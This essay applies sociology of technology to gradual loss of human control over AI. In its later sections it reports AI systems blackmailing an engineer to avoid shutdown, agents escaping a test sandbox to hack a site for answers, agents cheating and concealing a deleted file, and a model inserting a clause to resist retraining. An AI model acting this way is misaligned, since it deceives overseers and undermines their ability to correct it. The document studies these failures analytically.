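In 1936 the American sociologist Robert Merton published *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, a paper on why deliberate acts often have unexpected results. He blamed ignorance and error, but also people wanting an immediate benefit so much that they don't consider consequences they could have foreseen. For example, a hospital director with a full waiting room might buy triage software to shorten the wait without considering its other effects.

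Merton did not assume that unexpected results were bad. He pointed out that Karl Marx had predicted growing misery for workers, and that socialists who spread this prediction encouraged workers to organise, which helped prevent the prediction from coming true. Warnings about AI might also help prevent what they predict.

The British sociologist Anthony Giddens wanted to explain outcomes nobody chose without treating society as a force outside the people in it. In *The Constitution of Society* (1984), he argued that structures last only because people keep reproducing them as they act. For example, people who speak correct English help keep the language going, although they are only trying to talk to each other. The language also lets them say things they otherwise could not, so a structure enables people as well as constraining them.

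Giddens thought a person can do something without intending to. In one of his examples, a submarine officer means to change course, pulls the wrong lever and sinks the *Bismarck*. Giddens counted the sinking as the officer's act because the officer could have acted differently, and the ship would then have stayed afloat. He also thought that people who "have no choice" are still acting, unlike someone who blinks at a sudden movement. On this view, buying the software was still the hospital director's act, even though the director says there was no choice.

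Giddens's example of a result that nobody intended comes from a theory of ethnic segregation. Someone scatters two kinds of coin at random on a chessboard, then moves each coin until at least half of its neighbours are of its own kind. The coins end up in sharply separate blocks, a result Giddens called "everyone's doing and no one's". If the coins were families, none of them would have been hostile to the other group or wanted a divided city.

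Giddens criticised Merton's later argument that a seemingly pointless custom may survive because it meets a need of the group, as a ceremony does by bringing scattered members together. Societies do not have needs as people have wants, Giddens replied, so a researcher still has to explain why people attend the ceremony. The same applies to the claim that an economy "needs" automation, because someone has to want it and gain enough from it to pay for it.

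Klein and Kleinman thought constructivists had the opposite problem, because they described groups negotiating over a design but neglected the structures that made some groups stronger. In *The Social Construction of Technology*, they define structures as "rules of play" that give some people more resources and opportunities than others. They accept that people make these rules, but at any given moment each person faces them as something external. For example, a family looking for a flat has to deal with the city as it is that week. This is compatible with Giddens, who was explaining how structures last for years.

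Klein and Kleinman use Bijker's history of the fluorescent lamp as an example. Lamp makers and electricity companies settled on a bright lamp that kept up electricity sales, rather than a more efficient design that would have let customers use less. The lamp makers depended on the electricity companies to promote their products, and customers were scattered and uninformed. Klein and Kleinman conclude that access to the negotiations may explain the lamp better than the companies' ideas about lighting do. The lamp differs from the segregated chessboard because the companies chose it, and they had a great deal of control over a design that customers could not influence.

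### Five firms and a shared fund

People can choose every step without choosing the result. Suppose five payment firms split the cost of a fund that compensates customers for mistakes, with each firm paying an equal share. Each firm also employs staff who check what its software does. A firm that hands this oversight to AI saves $3 million a year, but the extra mistakes cost the fund $5 million, so all five firms, including that one, pay $1 million each.

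The table gives one firm's yearly result in millions of dollars, compared with a year in which all five keep their staff.

| Other firms that hand over oversight | This firm keeps its staff | This firm hands over oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +2 |
| 1 | −1 | +1 |
| 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | −3 | −1 |
| 4 | −4 | −2 |

In every row, the firm does better by 2 if it hands over oversight. If all five hand it over, each saves 3, loses 5 and ends at −2, whereas each would have ended at 0 if none had. No firm would gain by reversing its decision alone, because if it rehired its staff while the others did not, it would fall to −4.

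The economist Thomas Schelling studied choices of this kind in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973). He began with a magazine report on ice hockey players, who went without helmets even after a stick injured one player's brain. Some were vain, and many believed a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. One player called it foolish to go without a helmet but said he did so because the others did. "If the league made us do it, though, we'd all wear them," he said. Another player announced after the accident that he would wear a helmet whatever anyone said, but Schelling noted that television viewers could see he did not.

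Schelling also asked how many people have to cooperate before they are better off than if nobody did. In the five-firm example the answer is four. If three firms keep their staff, each gets −2, the same as if all five had handed over oversight. If four do, each gets −1, and the fifth gets +2 by handing over oversight while the others keep their staff. The four would resent the fifth, but they would still be better off than with no agreement. The agreement can therefore survive one defector but not two.

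The example leaves out anyone who isn't a firm. Customers might suffer in ways that compensation does not cover, and the staff lose their jobs. Even if the five firms agreed on what suited them best, other people could still face harms they had not chosen.

### Choosing, agreeing and correcting

Whether the five firms were in control depends on what "control" means. If it means that each firm chose freely, they were, since nobody forced any of them to dismiss its staff. If it means that together they could have agreed on something else, they may have been. Five firms that already shared a fund could have done this fairly easily, unless competition law stopped them, but it would have been much harder for 50,000 firms in different countries. If it means that they can still correct the result, they may or may not be in control.

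Claims about structural risk can be true even if individuals remain free to choose. If they required people to lose that freedom, the labour historians could refute them by finding one manager who acted on a preference. Individuals can also lose a choice without their society losing control. A law that makes everyone drive on the left removes a choice from each driver but gives drivers as a group more control over the traffic.

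The claims do not strictly require that agreement was impossible at the start either. Firms that could easily have agreed but never tried were careless, as a critic could rightly say, and firms that had no way to agree were unlucky. In both cases they might meet a year later, see what had happened and rehire their staff. The hockey players had not found a way to agree among themselves, but in 1979 their league made helmets compulsory for new players.

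Structural claims do require that people lose some or all of their power to correct a result. Suppose the five firms decide to go back together, which would be worth $2 million a year to each. If they rehire in the first year, at a cost of $1 million each, the change pays for itself in six months. If they wait ten years and have to rebuild whole departments at $20 million each, it takes ten years to pay off, and few managers plan that far ahead. They might also have nobody left who can tell which mistakes are draining the fund. To correct a result, people have to notice it, agree on what to do, and be able to do it before the damage becomes permanent.

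An outcome nobody chose is therefore not in itself a loss of control. People can also lose control through a decision they all made. For example, the five firms could vote unanimously to hand oversight to AI, destroy their old records and then find that they could not reverse the decision.

In the chapter *Structuration Theory, Empirical Research and Social Critique* (1984), Giddens defines control as a capability for "influencing the circumstances of action of others". People can have more or less of this capability, whereas his definition of agency requires only that they could have acted differently. A worker may therefore still be an agent in his sense after losing nearly all influence over an employer.

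He also argued that subordinates always have some influence over their superiors, because their superiors depend on them, which gives them something to bargain with. People would lose this source of influence in the gradual disempowerment scenario, where employers and governments stop needing them.

### Whether anyone ever controlled markets or cities

Critics can object that outcomes nobody chose are too common to count as lost control. Nobody chose the layout of most old cities or the price of bread. Winner's concept of drift describes such outcomes, and the Skolts did not choose a less equal community when they bought snowmobiles. If people never controlled these results, AI cannot take that control away from them.

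The objection succeeds against anyone who says that people used to decide together how their economies developed. But people can correct a result they did not plan. Nobody chose London's smog, for example. Households burned coal because it was a cheap way to keep warm, and one chimney made almost no difference. After smog killed thousands of people in December 1952, Parliament passed the Clean Air Act of 1956, which let councils ban smoke from whole districts and helped households pay for new fireplaces. The structural claim about AI is that such corrections will be harder to make than they are now, or than they would have been without AI.

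To claim that people will lose control is to compare the future with the past, so the claim needs an accurate account of how much control people had before. John Evelyn published a pamphlet against London's coal smoke in 1661, nearly 300 years before the Clean Air Act of 1956. For most of that time many Londoners could not vote, and the small group with the power to correct the smoke did not use it. Anyone who compares the future with an imagined past in which citizens promptly fixed problems will find a decline whatever happens.

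AI could also increase people's power to correct harmful outcomes. Software that spots harmful patterns early would help a health ministry act before a hospital's nurses did, and better translation and drafting might help governments negotiate. So the claim that this power is shrinking could be false, and researchers need a way to check it.

One approach would be for a bank regulator to send 100 fictitious loan applications a year through the country's banks, each designed to trigger a known mistake, and count how many mistakes the banks find and reverse within a week. If the count fell from 80 to 40 over five years as the banks handed more checking to AI, that would be a bad sign. A rise to 95 would suggest that the software had helped. But a bank might detect every mistake and still be unable to run for a day without the system that made them, so the regulator would also need to occasionally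 order banks to stop some practice, and record how long they took and what it cost them.

Debt or political deadlock can also make a government less able to correct problems, so researchers should compare industries or countries that adopted AI at different speeds. The clearest evidence of lost control would be a serious attempt at correction that failed, such as a law requiring people to resume checking payments that firms could not obey because nobody knew how to do the work. If nobody attempted such a law, it would be hard to say whether people had lost the power to pass it or were satisfied with things as they were.

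### AI agents that divide up the work

Two studies from late 2026 tested whether groups of AI agents produce results that a single agent would have avoided. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave teams several tasks, including one like the triage example. The agents had to write software that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal.

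The researchers asked the agents to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Catching 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95 percent goal, costs at least $1,445 per patient on average. With a limit of $1,000, the software can treat only 14 patients, so it must miss at least half of the cases.

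In one version, a lone agent wrote the whole program. In the other, a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents that could not message each other. All the agents in a team ran on the same model, and the researchers repeated most versions about 30 times on each of five Anthropic models. With the most capable model, Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases the software caught was about 59 percentage points lower when a team wrote it than when a lone agent did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

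Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of this gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have studied in bystanders who each leave it to someone else to help. They had another AI model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Mythos Preview's teams did each of these less often than the lone agent. When the researchers controlled for these three behaviours, the lone agent's average advantage across the models fell from 24 points to 4. This is good evidence that the behaviours matter, but the comparison is statistical, and runs with more testing may also have differed in other ways.

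The explanation worked less well on a second task, a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. There, the same behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on sepsis but the smallest, 3 points, on the recommender.

Asking agents to review each other's work did not reliably help, and a group chat helped only some models. On the sepsis task, the most reliable remedy was a written safety specification plus a designated safety lead who could change any part of the program. This suggests the teams had a different problem from the five firms. The coding agents shared a goal and gained nothing by ignoring a fault, so it was enough to tell one of them to find and fix faults. A safety lead at one payment firm could not change what the other four did, and they would still save $3 million by dismissing their staff.

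### AI agents that work for different people

Agents with different users are more like the five firms. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared one agent serving everybody with teams in which each person had a separate agent. They ran 77 scenarios in four settings, where the agents shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for adding code to a project before a deadline. The single agent usually did better than the teams.

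In the computing scenarios, four to sixteen researchers wanted more work done overnight than their budget allowed. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, teams that could not communicate achieved 7 percent of the best possible result, teams whose agents could send messages achieved 30 percent, and the coordinators achieved 64 percent. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 2, 12 and 32 percent.

Many agents did nothing at all, so this result can't be explained only by agents taking too much for their own users. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 percent to 10 percent. Some models made by OpenAI and Alibaba did interfere with other agents, cancelling or shrinking their jobs without consent about four to seven times a night. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. A group's total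 score can therefore rise while some members lose their say, which is a reason not to use the total as a measure of control.

In the clinic, separate agents did not always do worse than a coordinator. Each patient's agent tried to get an urgent appointment at a fully booked clinic, which meant moving someone else's routine visit. Sonnet 5's agents often offered the patient a waiting list or advice instead, and Opus 5's often booked a later day. When the researchers told every agent to insist on a same-day visit, use information that came through other callers and book before ending the call, the success rate of Opus 5's teams rose from 70.5 to 95.3 percent. The coordinator succeeded 84.3 percent of the time without those instructions.

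In the group orders and bookings, an agent often completed the purchase before reading a message from someone else's agent. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5's teams then honoured the request in 73 percent of cases, compared with 46 percent when the researchers reran the same cases without the rule. This is a clear example of Klein and Kleinman's "rules of play", since the agents and their users stayed the same and a change to the checkout produced a better result.

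### From simulated groups to societies

In experiments like these, researchers can run the same clinic twenty times with each of two sets of instructions, while historians cannot rerun the history of the bicycle with one rule changed. The experiments have shown that a group can get a bad result without hostile members, and that the remedy depends on the cause. The results are also directly relevant to firms that use teams of AI agents, provided their agents and tasks are similar to those in the experiments.

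Results from teams of AI agents are weaker evidence about societies of people. All the agents in a team usually run on the same model, so they may make the same choice at the same moment. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) found that, with some models, groups of nine agents did better when each agent received a different number than when all received the same one. People in a city already differ in what they know and want. They also have wages to lose, can strike or vote, and may remember for years who cheated them.

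A coordinator is also easier to accept in a simulation than in a real society. The researchers knew which result was best because they had assigned a value to every job. People disagree about what their society should achieve, and an agent that received everyone's requests and made all the decisions would raise the question of who controlled it.

Above all, the researchers could always correct their groups. When a team failed, they changed its instructions and started again, with no loss to the agents and no need to persuade a majority or overcome a firm that profited from the fault. A closer test would give five agents the payoffs of the five payment firms, let them propose and enforce their own rules, and make them lose more each round if they took back oversight. Researchers could then see how large a loss the agents would accept before they stopped correcting the result, though they would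 still have to find out whether people would stop at the same point.

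## Whether critiques built on designed artefacts apply to trained AI systems

Noble could trace 1950s machine tools to what managers wanted partly because people had written every instruction on the tapes. When a wrongly coded tape moved the Westinghouse machine with its drill still in the metal, someone could find the faulty code and ask who had written it. Most AI products sold today are trained systems, whose behaviour comes from optimisation on data and feedback rather than rules their makers wrote. An engineer can inspect every number inside such a system without finding an instruction to deceive its user.

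Constructivists and labour historians both answer determinism by tracing an artefact's features to people who wanted them. They can't give that answer for a feature of a trained AI system that nobody wanted and nobody knew about until the system was running. This problem is limited to explaining how the system behaves. A hospital director still chooses whether to buy triage software, and a historian can investigate that choice in the usual way.

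Winner's idea of drift doesn't fully cover trained AI systems either. The Skolts' snowmobiles worked as designed, and the surprises came from their effects on reindeer herding. A trained system can itself behave in ways its developers didn't expect.

### What people decide at each stage

Suppose a supplier trains triage software on old hospital records. Its staff decide which hospitals' records to use, how many years to go back and which details to remove. Nobody can read millions of records, so the staff find out later what is in them. In the 1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and one model learned that having asthma lowered the risk of death. The pattern was really in the records, because doctors had been sending asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the extra care had improved their chances.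 Software that followed the pattern could have ranked some of the most vulnerable patients as safe to wait.

The staff also decide what counts as a good answer. They might reward the software for agreeing with experienced nurses, in which case it would copy the nurses' prejudices along with their skill. Or they might reward it for predicting which patients a hospital admits within a day, which would favour the kinds of patient that hospitals already tend to admit. Feenberg would recognise both as technical codes. But the staff can't decide how the software will reach the target. If they reward it for shorter waits, it might learn to rate patients as less urgent.

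During training, a program adjusts the numbers inside the model, often many billions of them, a little at a time so that the model's answers score better. Developers choose the model's size and how much computing power to use, but they don't set the numbers by hand. They learn what the finished model can do by testing it.

Later adjustments to a trained model can also have unexpected effects. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that made it flatter users to an extreme degree and urge them to act on impulse. According to Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it, but the problem became apparent only when users reported it. Goodfire works on methods for looking inside models, so it has an interest in showing that ordinary tests are inadequate, but in this case they plainly were.

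People have more direct control over deployment. The supplier decides whether its software may only recommend an urgency level or may also move patients in the queue, and the hospital decides who can overrule it. Rules like these usually hold whatever the model has learned, but not always. According to InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment in July 2026 and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Users find gaps too. Amodei has written that "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model past its limits, can only be discovered empirically.

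People also decide at every stage how much testing to do before moving on. Minsky thought a programmer might not deserve full responsibility for a program whose limits he could not understand, but ignorance is a poor excuse for a supplier that skips the tests, because it has chosen not to find out what its software does.

### How Anthropic tried to stop Claude from blackmailing people

In 2025 Anthropic reported that, when tested in fictional dilemmas, AI models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why Anthropic's Claude 4 models did this. Training meant to make Claude behave well might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, the behaviour might have spilled over from training in other skills, or the safety training might have left a gap.

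They concluded that the gap between Claude's safety training and the dilemmas was largely to blame. The great majority of that training had consisted of ordinary conversations in which Claude had no tools, but in the dilemmas it could act by itself, for example by sending emails. They suggest that Claude reverted to patterns learned from its earlier training text, including science fiction about dangerous machines.

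A constructivist could accept part of this explanation. Anthropic's staff had sensibly chosen to train on conversations, because people mostly used the models that way, and the choice had consequences once the models had tools. But a historian with every memo from those years could not have worked out from that choice that blackmail would follow. Kutasov and colleagues had to experiment on the model, as a biologist would. They found, for instance, that in one dilemma Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more if the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Their case that the gap in training caused the misbehaviour also rests partly on the fact that filling the gap helped. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a remedy can work even when its absence didn't cause the problem, as aspirin does for a headache.

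To reduce misbehaviour, the researchers trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced a dilemma very like the test and behaved properly. Average misbehaviour across three tests fell only from 22 percent to 15 percent. It fell to about 3 percent when the examples included more of the assistant's ethical reasoning, and to about 1 percent with nearly three times as much of this material. A very different set of examples, in which a user faced the dilemma and the assistant only gave advice, did as well with one twenty-eighth of the text.

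Training on dilemmas like those in the test looked like the most direct method, but it improved the model's test score without improving its results on separate audits of its conduct. A company that relied on this method would have a worse idea of how its model behaved, despite the higher score. By contrast, when the triage supplier in the earlier example lowered its threshold, its engineers could predict how many more patients would go to the front of the queue.

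Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly on small and mid-sized models, and they admit they don't fully understand why some of their methods work. They add that a perfect score on their tests would not guarantee good conduct in other situations.

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), a colleague at the same company, was less encouraging. *Interpretability team priorities update* says that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team, which studies what happens inside models, now spends much of its time investigating incidents. Claude and other systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions their makers had forbidden. Investigators used to learn a lot from models' written reasoning, but newer models can solve more problems without it.

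The two accounts are compatible. Some kinds of training carry over well to new situations, but Anthropic's researchers have to experiment to find out which. Their intentions explain why they kept trying, but only the experiments explain why advice worked better than example.

### Two models from one company

Makers' choices still matter a great deal. On 1 December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, across 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

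OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. If cheating followed automatically from training an agent, the rates would be much closer together. The rates also differ widely between Google's own models, as the newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent of runs.

We can't tell from these figures which choices made the difference. Google may have worked hard to reduce cheating in Neon, or Neon may be capable enough to finish more tasks without cheating. The new generation of models doesn't fully explain the difference, because Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6 percent of runs. Noble could ask GE's engineers what they had been trying to do, and a historian would need similar interviews at Google.

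A low rate in one set of tests may not carry over to another. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran hacking tests with explicit rules and did not prompt any model to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models broke the rules. They included models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which together hold the top seven places in Gray Swan's ranking. When asked afterwards, the models called their conduct wrong less than half the time. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the AI monitor that read the transcripts may have missed some cases.

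People decided to release the model, regardless of how the cheating arose. A developer can run tests like Gray Swan's before it sells an agent, and a hospital can look at the results before it buys one. Noble's questions about what buyers asked for and which products they turned down therefore apply to a trained system as much as to a lathe.

A developer could also try to limit a dangerous ability by changing the training data. Suppose a company removes cyberattack material from that data, and its new model scores 80 percent on a hacking test instead of the 90 percent it would have scored otherwise. The removal has doubled the model's failure rate, but if the company's previous model scored only 30 percent, the new one is still far better at hacking. The company's choice would have weakened the ability without removing it, perhaps because much of the skill came from general programming, which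 the company wanted the model to be good at.

Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a method that may allow more exact control. It confines dual-use knowledge, which can serve harmless or harmful purposes, to separate modules that people can switch on or off. If this works in the largest models, a developer could restrict a model's knowledge almost as directly as GE's managers locked the dials on their machine tools.

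### Maize, scallops and speed bumps

People were making things that surprised them long before AI. In the 1960s, American seed companies switched most of their maize to hybrids with sterile male flowers so that they no longer had to pay workers to pull off the tassels by hand. In 1970, a new strain of leaf blight, to which these hybrids were unusually vulnerable, destroyed about 15 percent of the American crop. A labour historian could still correctly explain the companies' choice of hybrids by the wages it saved, even though nobody's wishes explain the blight.

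Drug companies expect their products to have effects they did not intend. Pfizer developed sildenafil for angina, then sold it as Viagra after men in an early trial reported erections. Regulators require trials because a drug's makers cannot reliably predict its effects in the body from what they designed it to do. Governments therefore have long experience with such products, and people don't conclude from this unpredictability that drugs are out of human control.

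Testing a trained system is harder than testing a drug in at least one respect, because the system's training data may describe the test. Kutasov and colleagues experimented on models whose initial training had finished before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, to make sure the models had not already been trained on it. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they stay out of training data. Developers also replace their models every few months, whereas the drug sildenafil is the same molecule it was in 1998.

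Strong constructivists, who attribute no effects to artefacts themselves, have trouble explaining the maize and the cheating agents, but actor-network theorists don't. Brey's survey of constructivism describes their principle of "generalised symmetry", under which social, natural and technical elements can all play the same kind of role in an explanation. One of Latour's examples is the speed bump, which does part of the job of a police officer posted to slow drivers down.

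A 1986 study by Latour's colleague Michel Callon is closer to the case of AI. Three marine biologists wanted to restock the scallops in the Bay of Saint-Brieuc, in Brittany. Their plan depended on local fishermen, other scientists and scallop larvae, which had to attach to collectors in the water. The larvae attached at first, but later most did not. The fishermen then dredged up the scallops that the biologists were protecting. In Callon's account, the larvae could spoil the plan just as the fishermen could, though without intending to.

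An engineer whose model learns the wrong thing is in much the same position as the biologists. On this theory, a historian can say that a particular model affected events without claiming that the model intended to, and without treating the abstraction "AI" as the thing that acted.

The sociologists Harry Collins and Steven Yearley criticised actor-network theory in 1992, objecting that Callon knew little about scallops beyond what the biologists had told him. Similarly, a historian who writes that a model cheated because training had rewarded cheating will often be repeating the explanation of the company that trained it. The theory also describes speed bumps and AI agents in the same terms, but anyone worried about control needs to know how they differ. For example, an AI agent, unlike a speed bump, might behave better while an inspector is watching.

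### When AI does the research

In the examples so far, people chose the data and the objective. Developers now use AI for a growing share of that work. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, placed staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks in 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

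They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, if the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI contributed about 0.8 of the increase and other causes, such as extra staff or computing power, the other 0.2.

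Both figures are uncertain. When METR included other developers' models in the analysis, the pace had risen only 1.4-fold. Outsiders also cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers move faster. Noble lacked vital Air Force records because they no longer existed, but historians of AI may be unable to see records they know exist.

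Anthropic had also set itself an early-warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its July models posed low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. A company can set a limit in advance and still be unsure whether its models have crossed it.

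METR measured the speed of the research, which doesn't tell us who was making the decisions. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) offer more direct evidence on that in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and gave each one a known fault to correct in another model, such as deception or excessive flattery. Each automated researcher searched the literature, proposed a training method and training data, trained the model for about half an hour, and then tried to improve on the result.

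The best of these methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting the automated researchers with the humans' ideas did not improve their performance.

Braverman described employers who moved planning from the shop floor to an office. In this experiment, software took over some of the office's planning. People kept control of the goals, since Chen and colleagues chose the ten faults and the benchmarks that defined success. They deliberately chose faults that public tests can already measure, so the result may not extend to faults that people find hard to recognise, where an automated researcher could make a mistake that nobody noticed.

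### Who belongs to a relevant social group

Pinch and Bijker's relevant social groups were made up of people, such as the makers and riders who disagreed about the bicycle, and they could all say what they wanted from it. When a model generates the training data, a sociologist who interviews only the people involved may never learn where a feature of the trained system came from.

*Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform* (Lundqvist, 2026) gives a small example. Lundqvist was testing whether specially written documents could train a model to accept correction and retraining, and asked Claude Opus 5.5 to help write them. The documents were supposed to make such acceptance believable "even in extreme cases", but Claude added a clause that let a model refuse to make an abhorrent change "with its own hands". The trained model never consented to objectionable retraining, however many documents Lundqvist used,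 although the same technique worked for other unusual beliefs.

When Lundqvist pressed for an explanation, Claude replied that the clause had not been part of the request and that the notes gave no reason for it. Lundqvist suspects that Claude does worse on tasks it dislikes, but a careless assistant might have made the same mistake, and one anecdote isn't enough to distinguish dislike from carelessness.

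It is hard to say which group wanted this clause. Lundqvist didn't, and nothing suggests that anyone at Anthropic asked for it in this experiment. Adding Claude to the relevant groups wouldn't help much, because nobody knows whether the clause meant anything to it. Treating Claude as merely Lundqvist's tool doesn't fit either, because the clause defeated the purpose of the work.

A sociologist could instead trace each design decision, asking which person or system proposed it, who could have rejected it, and whether anyone reviewed it. Suppose the triage supplier's AI agents run 400 training experiments in a month and its engineers read the reports on 20. The engineers' aims can help explain what the supplier kept from those 20, but their only decision about the other 380 was to trust the agents.

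The supplier's managers, its customers and the nurses would still be relevant groups and might still argue about the product, but only about features they had noticed. If five rival suppliers let the same model prepare their training data, the same unrequested rule could appear in all five products. A constructivist who noticed the similarity would look for a negotiation that explained it and would not find one. A nurse who complained about the rule might discover that no engineer at any of the firms had heard of it, although any firm could try to train it out once it knew.
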